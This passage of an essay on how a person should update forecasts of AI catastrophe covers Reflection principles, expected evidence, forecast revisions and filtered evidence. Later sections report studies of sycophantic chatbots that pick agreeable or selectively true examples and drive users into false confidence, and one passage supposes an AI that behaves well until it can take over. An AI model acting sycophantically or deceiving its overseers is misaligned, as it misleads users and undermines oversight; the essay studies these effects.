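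Ruth's case could be similar. Suppose she is about to start taking an anxiety tablet that, as a side effect, brings every user's estimate of AI catastrophe to 5%, whatever has happened in AI. She now knows what her estimate will be in December 2027, but she should stay at 20% because she has learned nothing about AI.

In van Fraassen's telling of the Sirens episode from Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but expects to think it leads to peace and happiness while he hears the Sirens' song. Rather than compromise between these opinions, he orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can't act on the later one. Ruth could take a similar precaution by committing money to AI safety research now, before the tablet makes her less willing to give it.

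Forgetting causes a different problem. The person who expects to forget tonight's spaghetti knows more now than they will later, so they have no reason to defer to their later credence. Frank Arntzenius gets the same effect without any forgetting in a case that Briggs also discusses. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will go to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks will replace the memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain path knows where they are, but also knows that on arrival their credence in having come through the mountains will drop to 50%, because their memories would be the same either way.

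In Briggs's own example of a change in standards, an agnostic is deciding whether to join a doctoral programme at William James University, where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic is 90% confident that studying there would make them believe in God. Briggs says the university might corrupt the student's judgment, teach the student to notice a kind of evidence they had been missing, or do some of both. Ruth could ask the same about a job at an AI company where nearly all her colleagues are optimists. If she expects to absorb their mood, her later estimate would be little evidence about the danger. If she expects to learn how the company's systems work, and knows that what she learns will be reassuring, she should already be less worried before her first day.

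### What Reflection requires of Ruth

Briggs proposes a narrower rule, Qualified Reflection, which applies only when a person is certain that they will conditionalize and that anything they come to accept as evidence will be true. The rule also relies on the theorem's assumptions about self-knowledge and the range of possible evidence, and on the further assumption that people can be certain conditionalizing is the right way to update.

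Under these conditions, being at 5% in December 2027 would mean that Ruth had learned something that supports 5% by her present standards. Several different pieces of news might do that, but her present credence given any one of them is 5%. So her present credence given that she will have learned one of them is also 5%.

The drug, spaghetti and monk examples all violate the first condition. Ruth's plan also violates it if she will end up at 5% whatever she learns, because some of what she might learn would support an estimate of 20% or more.

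For people who can't be certain that they will conditionalize, Briggs gives a rule for partial trust, called Distorted Reflection:

P(H | my later credence will be r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence their evidence would justify. Briggs illustrates it with Persi, a magician and an exceptionally persuasive friend. You are 90% confident that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will leave you certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your present credence in heads, given that he will make you certain of it, should therefore be 95%, which is five percentage points below the certainty he will produce, so D is 5 points.

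For the tablet, D is 5% minus 20%, or −15 points. Subtracting −15 points from 5% gives 20%, so Ruth's estimate stays the same. The formula holds for any coherent set of credences, so Ruth can't use it to work out how much distortion to expect. It implies only that if she is certain of reaching 5% and remains at 20%, she must attribute the whole difference to distortion.

Ruth still faces the $15 loss if she takes the tablet. Briggs argues that this loss is a sign of self-doubt, which is a lesser problem than incoherence. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it won't is incoherent, but someone who merely suspects that they hold contradictory beliefs isn't contradicting themselves, and may have good evidence for the suspicion. Similarly, a person who fails to conditionalize is incoherent over time, whereas a person who violates Reflection suspects that they will be. Michael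 Rescorla's *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) supports this distinction. Rescorla shows that without some doubtful assumptions about infallibility, a person who conditionalizes but violates Reflection doesn't face a sure loss, while someone who updates in any other way still does. Van Fraassen's reply, *Reflection and conditionalization* (2023), notes that Rescorla weakens both the concept of sure loss and the conditions on how well people know their own minds.

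So Ruth can foresee a biased fall without being incoherent. She might say, "By next December I'll have talked myself down to 5%, and I'll be wrong to." Like a smoker who predicts a relapse, she can predict the fall without endorsing it. She contradicts herself if she endorses the fall as an improvement in accuracy, or arranges it for that reason. Her present credences imply that 5% is the less accurate estimate, so she would be choosing a method that she expects to fail. If she takes the tablet only to sleep, she avoids this contradiction, although she may still be making a bad trade.

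### Van Fraassen's defence

Van Fraassen didn't accept that the counterexamples refute Reflection. In his 1995 paper, he defended the principle by asking whether the person will be in control of their opinions at the later time.

Van Fraassen argues that if they won't, they may not have opinions for the principle to apply to. Reflection doesn't apply to someone who expects to be dead. It also doesn't apply to someone who expects to be talking in their sleep or repeating what a hypnotist has planted, because those words wouldn't express what the person thinks. Van Fraassen treats the LSQ drug the same way. On this view, Ruth's 5% under the influence of the tablet wouldn't be an estimate.

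If the person will be in control, van Fraassen appeals to their integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to become materialists in philosophy, and then learns that their own diet will lack the nutrient for five years. They should resolve to change their mind only for good reasons and to discount any new sympathy for materialism, rather than simply predict that they will become a materialist, as they might predict that their hair will turn grey. Similarly, people who use the pain of their chilblains to forecast rain start to wait for a stronger pain if the chilblains get worse.

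Van Fraassen compares such a resolution to an answer to a marriage proposal. Someone who replies that they fully intend to marry, and that 78% of such intentions lead to marriage, offers a statistic when the other person wanted a commitment. If Ruth's friend asks whether she will judge next year's evidence fairly, a forecast of 5% is a similarly odd answer.

This defence works best against the kind of plan Ruth announced. She intends to bring the change about herself, without being drugged or hypnotised. If she can judge the evidence fairly and intends not to, she can't excuse the result as something that will happen to her. Van Fraassen admits that people make such choices, and doesn't think epistemic integrity must always come first in daily life.

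The defence is weaker for the many cases between full control and none. Van Fraassen's own list of these cases includes alcohol, fear and fatigue, and Ruth already suffers from fear and fatigue. Patrick Maher's example is a drinker who knows that ten drinks will leave them overconfident, and who regards the overconfidence as truly their own. Van Fraassen dismisses this as an unrealistic cliché, partly because nobody can be sure what the drink will do. But if the drinker thinks overconfidence is much more likely than its opposite, that is enough reason to leave the car keys at home, however sincerely they intend to judge their driving fairly. A person who has talked themselves out of worries before has the same kind of evidence about what they will do next time. Briggs's rule is the better guide for Ruth because it allows people to use that evidence.

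Van Fraassen also argued that, because of conservation of expected evidence, people who accept conditionalization seem unable to reject Reflection. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither principle entails the other, and that any connection between them depends on implausible assumptions about how well people know their own minds. According to Briggs, van Fraassen's argument confuses the opinions a person might actually reach with the opinions they think they might reach.

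Suppose Ruth will respond correctly to every piece of news in 2027 but doesn't know this. She remembers giving in to comforting thoughts before and expects to do it again, so her expected credence is below 20%. She therefore violates Reflection even though she will conditionalize perfectly. She has misjudged her own character but made no mistake about AI. Given Weisberg's objection, we can't infer from her forecast alone that she will update badly. The objection doesn't affect Qualified Reflection, which applies only to people who are certain that they will conditionalize.

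### Which future self to trust

Someone with a phobia of flying may know on the ground that a crash is extremely unlikely, and also know that it will feel quite likely during take-off. In this case their earlier, calmer judgment is more reliable, so they shouldn't raise their estimate before leaving home. They expect the later rise to come from fear, not from anything they learn about the aircraft.

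Ruth made her estimate while sleeping badly, and by December 2027 she may be able to think more clearly. She could then judge the risk better, even though she would also be more comfortable. But if Ruth believes this, she already has a reason to doubt her 20% estimate, and she can start correcting it now instead of waiting a year.

Many people who worry about AI expect to become more frightened when they see a much more powerful system at work. Some treat that expected fear as a reason to worry more today, because by then they will have seen the system itself. Anyone who reasons this way must give the same credit to any relief they might feel after looking closely at the system, rather than dismiss it as denial.

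Closeness can also make people calm for bad reasons, since they get used to things quickly. A system that would once have alarmed them may seem harmless because they use it at home and their everyday problems haven't changed. In that case, their calm is more a result of habit than evidence of low danger.

People also don't need perfect judgment to trust their future selves on average. Briggs discusses "Rational Joe", a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock, who sometimes gives evidence too much weight and sometimes too little. Joe expects these errors to cancel out, so his present credence matches his expected future credence. Ruth can't expect the same of an effort to feel better, because all the errors she has reason to expect from it would lower her estimate.

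Ruth can work out how much to trust the 5% by asking how likely she is to reach it in each kind of future. Suppose she has a 60% chance of being at 5% in December 2027 if no catastrophe is coming, and a 40% chance if one is. Then reaching 5% would be weak evidence of safety, and her present credence in catastrophe, conditional on reaching it, should be about 14%. For her to trust the 5% fully, she would have to be 4.75 times as likely to reach it if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If her chance in the safe futures stayed at 60%, her chance in the others would have to be below 13%. But Ruth chose 5% because she thought she could live with it. If she also plans to reach it for that reason, she is about as likely to be at 5% in the futures that end in catastrophe as in the ones that don't.

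## When a fall can be expected without bias

Some falls in a catastrophe estimate can be predicted without wishful thinking. If Ruth reaches January 2035 without a catastrophe, only two of the ten years she worried about will be left, and her estimate for the whole period should be far below 20%. She can foresee that fall today and even think it likely. Conservation of expected evidence allows this because it fixes only the average of her possible future estimates, and the most likely change can still be a fall.

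### Direction and average

A rational person can often predict the direction of their next change of mind, as long as the changes they expect average out to zero. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. The 99% chance of a one-point rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a 99-point fall. People often shorten the theorem to the claim that the direction can't be predicted, and the usual analogy is with traders, who would already have bid up a share that everyone expected to rise. That claim holds for someone at 50% whose evidence is equally likely to point either way with equal strength, but it fails in most other cases.

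Ordinary evidence works the same way, though less dramatically. In January 2022 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Suppose the next piece of campaign news would move a forecaster to 63% if it favoured Macron and to 54% if it didn't. These average to 60% only if favourable news is twice as likely as unfavourable news. The forecaster has good reason to expect favourable news, since they think Macron will probably win, and such news is more likely if he is going to win. For the same reason, Ruth could expect the spring safety report to be reassuring.

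Yudkowsky's later Facebook post about AI forecasts seems to make the mistake in the slogan, though his 2007 essay doesn't. The post describes most people as slowly updating in predictable directions, while a slightly better Bayesian jumps ahead and spends the remaining years on "a random epistemic walk like a sane person with self-respect". In the simplest random walk, each step is equally likely to go up or down by the same amount. Such a walk is a martingale, but a martingale can also take many small steps down and an occasional large one up. An estimate of 2% can't take equal steps in both directions for long, because it can fall by at most two points but rise by as many as 98.

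The post is right that someone who reacts too weakly to each piece of news will also produce a steady trend, so a trend is some evidence of sluggishness. The person's record across many questions is better evidence. If the things they rate at 80% happen about 80% of the time, in both early and late forecasts, the drift in between is probably not a sign of bias.

The recent record suggests that forecasts of AI capabilities have been sluggish. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. AI experts did better than superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, but they also underestimated progress. These errors weren't independent, since one trend running faster than expected would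 make many forecasts wrong in the same direction. They also concern what AI can do, so they don't settle whether estimates of catastrophe have been too low.

### What a safe year is worth

Suppose Ruth spreads her 20% evenly over the years from 2027 to 2036. Of her 1,000 equally likely futures, 20 contain a catastrophe in 2027, another 20 contain one in 2028, and so on. If she learns nothing during 2027 except that no catastrophe has happened, she can rule out 20 futures. Of the remaining 980, 180 contain a later catastrophe, so her estimate falls to 18.4%. After five safe years, 100 of the remaining 900 futures contain a catastrophe, so her estimate is 11.1%.

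At the start of 2027, she gives herself a 98% chance that her estimate will reach 18.4% and a 2% chance of a catastrophe, which would take it to 100%. The average, weighted by these chances, is about 18% + 2%, or 20%.

If Ruth learned only whether a catastrophe had happened, her estimate would fall to 5% in late November 2034, provided none had happened by then. The chance of that is about 84%, the most the theorem allows, because her estimate can only fall gradually towards zero or jump to 100%. But one safe year would lower it by less than two of the 15 points she needs by December 2027.

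She also can't lower her estimate in advance. The 18.4% is her estimate given that 2027 is safe, which she doesn't yet know. If she adopted it now, she would be ruling out the 20 futures with a catastrophe in 2027 before she had evidence against them. Moving straight to 5% would mean assuming that nearly eight years will pass safely, and those are the years in which she fears a catastrophe.

Someone who lowers an estimate early, in anticipation of a fall, can look like the better forecaster. Suppose Ruth gives ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance each, and a friend gives each of them 1%. Nine never happen, and Ruth's estimates for those nine fall below 1% as their deadlines approach. The tenth does happen. The friend seems to have reached the low estimate first in nine cases out of ten. But the friend's average squared error is 0.098 and Ruth's is 0.090, because the friend's larger error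 on the tenth disaster outweighs the smaller errors on the other nine. If Ruth had compared their records after only the first few deadlines, she might well have concluded that her friend was right.

How much a safe year lowers Ruth's estimate depends on how much of the danger she had expected in that year. If she had expected all of it between 2032 and 2036, five safe years would leave her estimate at 20%. If she had expected half of it in 2027 and 2028, two safe years would lower her estimate to 11.1%.

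An estimate for catastrophe *ever* may not fall at all. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% by the end of 2036 and 35% ever. They are certain that AI will eventually surpass human experts at nearly everything, and they think that whenever such AI arrives, there will be a 35% chance of immediate catastrophe. Their 20% then implies a 57% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036. If they spread that 57% evenly over the ten years, and five years pass without its arrival, their estimate for 2036 falls to 14%. Their estimate for "ever" is still 35%, because they have learned nothing from the delay about how the arrival will go.

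If the catastrophe is extinction and it happens in 2027, nobody will be left in January 2028 to raise their estimate to 100%. Everyone who checks then will be in a future where it didn't happen, and with nothing else to go on, their estimate will have fallen. Ruth can therefore correctly say, "If I'm here in a year, I expect my estimate to be lower," but her 20% estimate must still include the futures in which she isn't here.

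This also limits what survivors can learn from the record. People can check a weather forecaster because they live through both wet and dry days, but nobody would survive to record an extinction forecast that came true. Survival is more likely if the danger was small, so it is some evidence of a small danger. But ten years of falling estimates wouldn't show that people who started at 20% had been too worried, since survivors would see those falls even if 20% had been right.

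### Estimates that should probably rise

A person can also expect to become more worried about something they think won't happen. Someone drifting down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. They think a waterfall would have a one in ten chance of being big enough to kill them, so they put their chance of dying at 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that they will have seen no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will have seen the sign and their estimate will drop to zero.

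Drivers are in a similar position before a trip that might be cancelled. Their chance of an accident that day gradually rises as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels. Once they are on the road, it falls with each mile they complete safely.

Ruth's 20% could have the same structure. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that AI will surpass human experts at nearly everything by 2030. If it does, she sees a 25% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2036, and otherwise none. She should then be 80% confident that her estimate will rise to 25% by 2030. It would probably fall later, after people had lived with such systems for a few years without disaster. That would make December 2027 a bad deadline, because she would be looking for comfort while her estimate was probably still rising.

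This pattern depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. The person in the boat can't tell how big the waterfall is until they reach it. If they could hear it from a mile away, a quiet river might reassure them even as the missing sign worried them. Research on whether AI systems deceive their developers could provide similar early evidence. People who think a dangerous AI would behave well until it could take over shouldn't expect much reassurance from good behaviour, but they also can't treat bad behaviour as strong confirmation of that theory.

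The predicted rise is also limited in size. Suppose that in 2023 someone thought OpenAI's future model GPT-6 was 80% likely to be frighteningly capable, and put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their overall estimate should have been 42%, with an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of falling to 10%.

Suppose the same person had answered while GPT-6 still felt remote, and had said 20% where they should have said 50%. Their overall estimate would then have been 18%. If they knew that seeing a frighteningly capable GPT-6 would send them to 50%, and they trusted that reaction, then 18% was too low. Expecting a rise to 50% is consistent with the theorem if they start from 42%, but not if they start from 18%.

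A steady rise can even continue for years. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives the example of a person who believes that either an AI apocalypse will happen or someone, at some random time, will find a way to align AI. Each month without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the person's estimate of apocalypse rises slowly. A credible solution would lower it sharply.

This model can fit Ruth's 20% as well as the even spread does. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe will come at the very end of 2036 unless someone solves alignment first, and she gives a solution an 80% chance, spread evenly over the ten years. The table compares her estimates under the two models if the years pass with neither a catastrophe nor a solution.

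| | Danger spread evenly over ten years | Danger at the end of 2036 unless someone solves alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| After one year | 18.4% | 21.7% |
| After five years | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| After nine years | 2.4% | 71.4% |
| Event that would break the trend | Catastrophe | Solution |
| Chance of that event in 2027 | 2% | 8% |

Uneventful years lower the estimate in one column and raise it in the other, so Ruth has to know why she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before she can say how a quiet 2027 would change her estimate. If her reasons fit the right-hand column, her estimate has an 8% chance of falling to 5% or lower by December 2027. That would happen only if the solution were found, which would take her estimate to zero.

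In both of these models, a person who sees a trend in their own estimate would be wrong to "just update all the way" to where it seems to be heading, which is 0% in one model and 100% in the other, because they would be ignoring the event that could reverse it. Jumping ahead makes more sense when one specific belief has kept the estimate where it is. If Ruth stays as low as 20% only because she thinks AI can't do a certain thing, and AI then does it, she should revise her estimate fully at once. An outsider who sees only the trend usually can't tell which of these situations a person is in. The trend may even come from counting the same evidence several times, in which case the estimate should be moved back.

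### How often an estimate should move

Even a rational estimate of AI catastrophe might change several times a week. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa imagines an estimate that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%, which takes about 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the estimate moves almost every working day.

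The number follows from Augenblick and Rabin's result that expected movement, the sum of squared changes in an estimate, equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. At 50%, the uncertainty p(1 − p) is 0.25, and it must fall to zero by the time the question is settled. Each one-point step adds 0.01², or 0.0001, of movement, so the expected number of steps is 0.25 divided by 0.0001, or 2,500. Ruth's uncertainty at 20% is 0.16, so she could expect 1,600 steps, or about three a week.

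Lawrence Chan replied that the count depends heavily on the size of the steps. With steps of ten points, a person who starts at 50% can expect only 25. The count can also vary widely around its average. Someone who starts at 1% and moves in one-point steps can expect 99 steps, but half the time the first step takes them to zero and they take no more.

Chan's more extreme case resembles Ruth's even spread. Someone puts a 50% chance on catastrophe, spreads it evenly over the next ten years and receives no other evidence. Their estimate falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and moves by more than one point only in the week of the catastrophe. For Ruth, the typical weekly fall would be about 0.04 points. The total expected squared movement is the same as in Kwa's model, but nearly all of it comes from the small chance of one very large jump.

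Kwa and Chan then agreed in a joint statement that some models imply a change of at least one point in most weeks and others don't. They thought Chan's case, in which no evidence arrives until the end, almost never describes a sufficiently intelligent reasoner. Superforecasters make many small changes, and rounding these into fewer, larger ones makes their forecasts on near-term questions less accurate. Kwa thought a person can reasonably make frequent small changes to their estimates about AI. Chan was unsure whether most people should, but thought it plausible for those who learn a lot about AI in an average week. Neither advised aiming for a weekly change, since fixating on individual news stories is a poor way to forecast. They also noted that people's emotions fluctuate in ways that a reported estimate may not reflect.

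Frequent changes in Ruth's estimate are therefore no sign that she is reasoning badly, and an estimate that has stayed at exactly 20% for a year might be more suspicious. Repeated swings between the same two numbers, however, can be a sign of bad reasoning. Suppose she expects to be at 20% on good days and 30% on bad ones. The limits on large changes give her at most a two-thirds chance of ever rising from 20% to 30%, and at most a seven-eighths chance of ever falling back. A full cycle therefore has a probability of at most 7/12, and ten in a row have a probability below 0.5%. If she expects ten such swings by the summer, she must expect most of them to come from something other than new evidence. She may be paying attention to different considerations on different days, or her estimate may vary with how well she has slept.

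### A forecast that changed direction

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a long series of revisions to its forecasts of when AI will reach certain capabilities. None of these is an estimate of catastrophe. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the year by which two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each thought there was an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

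| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

By January 2026 Kokotajlo had postponed the date four times in a year. The Guardian ran a story headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", one of several reports that the group said contained substantial errors. A frightened reader might have taken the postponements as a trend and expected more.

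In April, the next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), instead moved both forecasters' AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029. In November, the forecasters also gave chances between 35% and 65% that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main new evidence was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimating that Anthropic was progressing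 at about twice its historical rate.

Conservation of expected evidence applies to a fixed proposition, such as AGI by the end of 2030, but not directly to a median date. Someone who always thinks there is an even chance of AGI within the next four years can predict that their median will move back by a year for each year without AGI. Kokotajlo's credence in AGI by the end of 2030 was above 50% in early 2025, about 50% in January 2026 and above 50% again by April. The passage of time can't fully explain the fall between early 2025 and January 2026, because Kokotajlo's median moved back by more than three years in about twelve months. Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that events seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

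Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many people who revised their forecasts that month were making up for earlier failures to update. AI companies had already described their internal pace of development, and Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find. The AI Futures Project, unusually, had published a model that partly shows what it expected. Even the most aggressive version, based on Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much by November 2026 as METR's figures implied. A large revision is the correct response to evidence considered that unlikely. If Mowshowitz is right, the mistake was to consider it so unlikely in August. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

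Since August, the group's published forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for governments or companies slowing development. Mowshowitz also points out that the time until an AI has a given capability differs from the time until humans can no longer change course, and from the time until everyone is dead.

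The timing can still affect Ruth's estimate. Suppose she thinks, like the person described earlier, that the arrival of AI better than human experts carries a 35% risk of immediate catastrophe, and that it has a 57% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. If news like November's raised that 57% to 95%, her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by the end of 2036 would rise from 20% to 33%, even though she had learned nothing about how dangerous such an AI would be. Her estimate of the risk of it ever happening would stay at 35%. If forecasts later put the arrival further off, her estimate for 2036 would fall again, and she would be right to feel some relief, but only because she could expect more time before the same danger.

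## Looking for reassurance in chosen evidence

Ruth can't make the news good, but she can choose what to read. She could spend 2027 among optimists, mute everyone else and ask a chatbot for comfort on bad nights. This would give her filtered evidence, which is evidence that a person or process has selected because it favours one conclusion. She can seek it out without violating conservation of expected evidence, as long as she takes the selection into account.

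### An adviser who nearly always reassures

Suppose Ruth takes her worries to an adviser who follows AI closely and hates to upset people. She thinks the adviser has a 95% chance of telling her not to worry if a catastrophe is coming by the end of 2036, and a 98% chance if none is coming.

Of her 1,000 equally likely futures, the adviser reassures her in 190 of the 200 that contain a catastrophe and in 784 of the 800 that don't. If the adviser reassures her, she is in one of 974 futures, 190 of which contain a catastrophe, so her estimate falls from 20% to 19.5%. In the other 26 futures the adviser admits to being worried. Ten of those contain a catastrophe, so her estimate rises to 38.5%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is still 20%.

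Ruth can pick this adviser because reassurance is almost certain and still reason faultlessly, but the reassurance will lower her estimate of AI catastrophe by only about half a percentage point.

Her reasoning goes wrong if she treats the adviser's opinion as being as informative as the independent safety report. Reassurance would then lower her estimate to 12.5%, and a warning would raise it to 33.3%. Since she is 97.4% sure of hearing reassurance, her expected estimate after the conversation would be 13%. She could therefore predict a fall of seven points before the conversation, and nothing she expected to learn about AI would justify it.

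The error grows with repetition. If Ruth consulted three such advisers and counted each as an independent report, three reassurances would take her to about 4.5%, enough to meet her December target within the week. Counted correctly, they would take her to 18.5%. To reach 5% with correct counting, she would need 51 of these advisers all to reassure her, and she should give that only a 30% chance. Even this assumes that each adviser formed their opinion separately. Optimists read one another, as pessimists do, so the fiftieth would probably add almost nothing to the first few.

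Consulting a one-sided source also takes time away from better ones, a loss that doesn't show up in the average. While Ruth talks to the adviser, she isn't reading the safety report, from which she could have learned much more about the next ten years. She may decide the peace is worth that loss, but then she can't claim to have looked into the question.

### Judging a one-sided case

Ruth may know exactly what an optimist will conclude without knowing how good the argument will be, so the quality of the argument can be evidence even when the conclusion isn't.

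Suppose she is about to read a long essay by a well-known optimist. She thinks the essay has a 40% chance of making a strong case if no catastrophe is coming, and a 20% chance if one is, because the optimist would then have less good material. A strong case would lower her estimate to 11.1%, and a weak one would raise it to 25%. She gives these outcomes probabilities of 36% and 64%, so her average estimate after reading would be 20%.

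An essay written to comfort Ruth can therefore give her good reason to worry more. If a capable optimist has had a year to prepare and offers little beyond the observation that people once panicked about other technologies, that is evidence that few better arguments were available. It makes sense for her to estimate beforehand how convincing the essay is likely to be, given that its author was looking only for points on one side, and then to update on how much stronger or weaker the actual case is.

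This is harder than it sounds because a writer can make weak evidence persuasive or good evidence unconvincing. How convinced Ruth feels may therefore depend more on the prose than on the evidence. She will do better if she lists the essay's facts and asks which of them she would have expected to find there anyway.

Ignoring one-sided arguments altogether would be a mistake too. A mathematician who looked only for a proof of a theorem, and never for a counterexample, has still proved it if the proof is valid. Similarly, if an optimist points Ruth to a method that reliably detects deception in AI systems, and anyone can check that it works, its value doesn't depend on the optimist's motives.

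Most facts in such essays are weaker than a proof, and their value depends on how many other facts the writer could have chosen. Suppose researchers run several independent tests of AI systems, each as informative as the spring safety report. An optimistic adviser sees all the results, then tells Ruth about one good result or, if there are none, admits it.

| Number of tests the adviser saw | Ruth's estimate after hearing of a good result | Ruth's estimate after hearing there was none |
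|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 15.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 18.8% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 99.6% |

The adviser tells the truth in every case. But with ten tests to choose from, they would almost certainly have had a good result to mention even if a catastrophe were coming, so hearing about one gives Ruth almost no evidence of safety. She has to update on the fact that this adviser reported a good result, as well as on the result itself. She can often find out what she needs by asking how many other results there were.

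The right-hand column also gives her a reason to notice when good news is missing. If an optimistic newsletter has carried encouraging alignment research every month for two years and then runs an issue with none, that issue may be stronger evidence than all the earlier articles.

### Asking a chatbot for comfort

Chatbots are available at three in the morning, when advisers usually aren't. They also tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with what a user believes or seems to believe at the expense of accuracy. This is partly because they are trained on human ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly.

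*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats the problem as one of sampling. In its model, a user tells a chatbot what they believe, and the chatbot replies with an example of the kind that would be common if the belief were true. The user doesn't know the example was chosen this way and treats it as independent evidence.

If Ruth types that she thinks humanity will be fine, a chatbot of this kind will pick its examples as though no catastrophe were coming. By her own figures, 70% of them will be reassuring, whatever the truth is. If she counts each example as an independent report, her expected estimate of the chance of catastrophe after one answer is 18.75%, which is also what a friend certain of safety would predict. If she types that she thinks humanity is doomed, her expected estimate is 25%.

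Batista and Griffiths assume that users voice each belief in proportion to their credence in it. Ruth would then express hope four times in five and fear one time in five, so her expected estimate would stay at 20%. Across many such users, the average estimate would not change. But a single user who keeps getting examples that fit the same belief becomes steadily more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

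Someone who wants comfort will not divide their messages like this. If Ruth expresses hope every time, her expected estimate falls with every answer. After ten answers, seven reassuring and three alarming, her estimate would be 3.8%. But she should have expected seven reassuring answers out of ten from this chatbot in any case, so her estimate should have stayed at 20%.

Batista and Griffiths ran an online experiment with 557 people to see whether real users make this mistake. Participants learned that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule. In each of three rounds they guessed the rule and rated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot gave them a new sequence. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but someone who sees 2-4-6 may well guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

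When the chatbot supplied even numbers at random, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game without instructions about which sequences to choose, 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% whose chatbot was told to supply only sequences that fitted their guess. Those sequences all obeyed the real rule too, so participants went wrong without seeing any false examples. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic versions did.

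The task took most people about five minutes, and the researchers chose a rule that people could hardly discover from confirming examples. Among those who saw random sequences, 16% also dropped out without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw only confirming sequences. The gap between 29.5% and 5.9% is probably too large for dropouts to explain, but it isn't a basis for predicting how far a chatbot would shift someone's long-held belief about AI.

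*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to test two possible remedies, accurate chatbots and well-informed users. The simulated user starts at 50% on some question and has 100 exchanges with a chatbot, which sees two relevant facts each time and mentions one. In some fraction of its replies, the chatbot chooses whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of something false.

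When the chatbot could invent facts and pandered in every reply, half of the users who trusted it had this outcome. Even when it pandered in only a tenth of its replies, the outcome was significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made the outcome less common but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly.

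Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge facing a clever prosecutor, an example from the economics of persuasion. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. By choosing what to investigate, the prosecutor can leave the judge 50% confident of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the rest. The judge's average credence in guilt is still 30%, but the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

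Ruth could be persuaded in the same way, and within the same limit. If she sleeps well at 15% or lower, a chatbot whose policy she understood perfectly could lower her estimate that far up to 94% of the time, but the other 6% of the time she would become certain of catastrophe. Understanding the policy also limits how often she can be badly wrong. If a catastrophe is coming and she correctly allows for the chatbot's policy, there is at most a 21% chance that her estimate will ever fall to 5%. There is no such limit if she trusts the chatbot as she would an independent source.

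She can roughly check how strong the chatbot's reassurance is as evidence by opening two new conversations, saying in one that she thinks the danger is exaggerated and in the other that she thinks it is underrated, and asking each time whether she is right. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is equally likely whatever the truth is, so the likelihood ratio is one and her estimate should not change.

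### Reading until reassured

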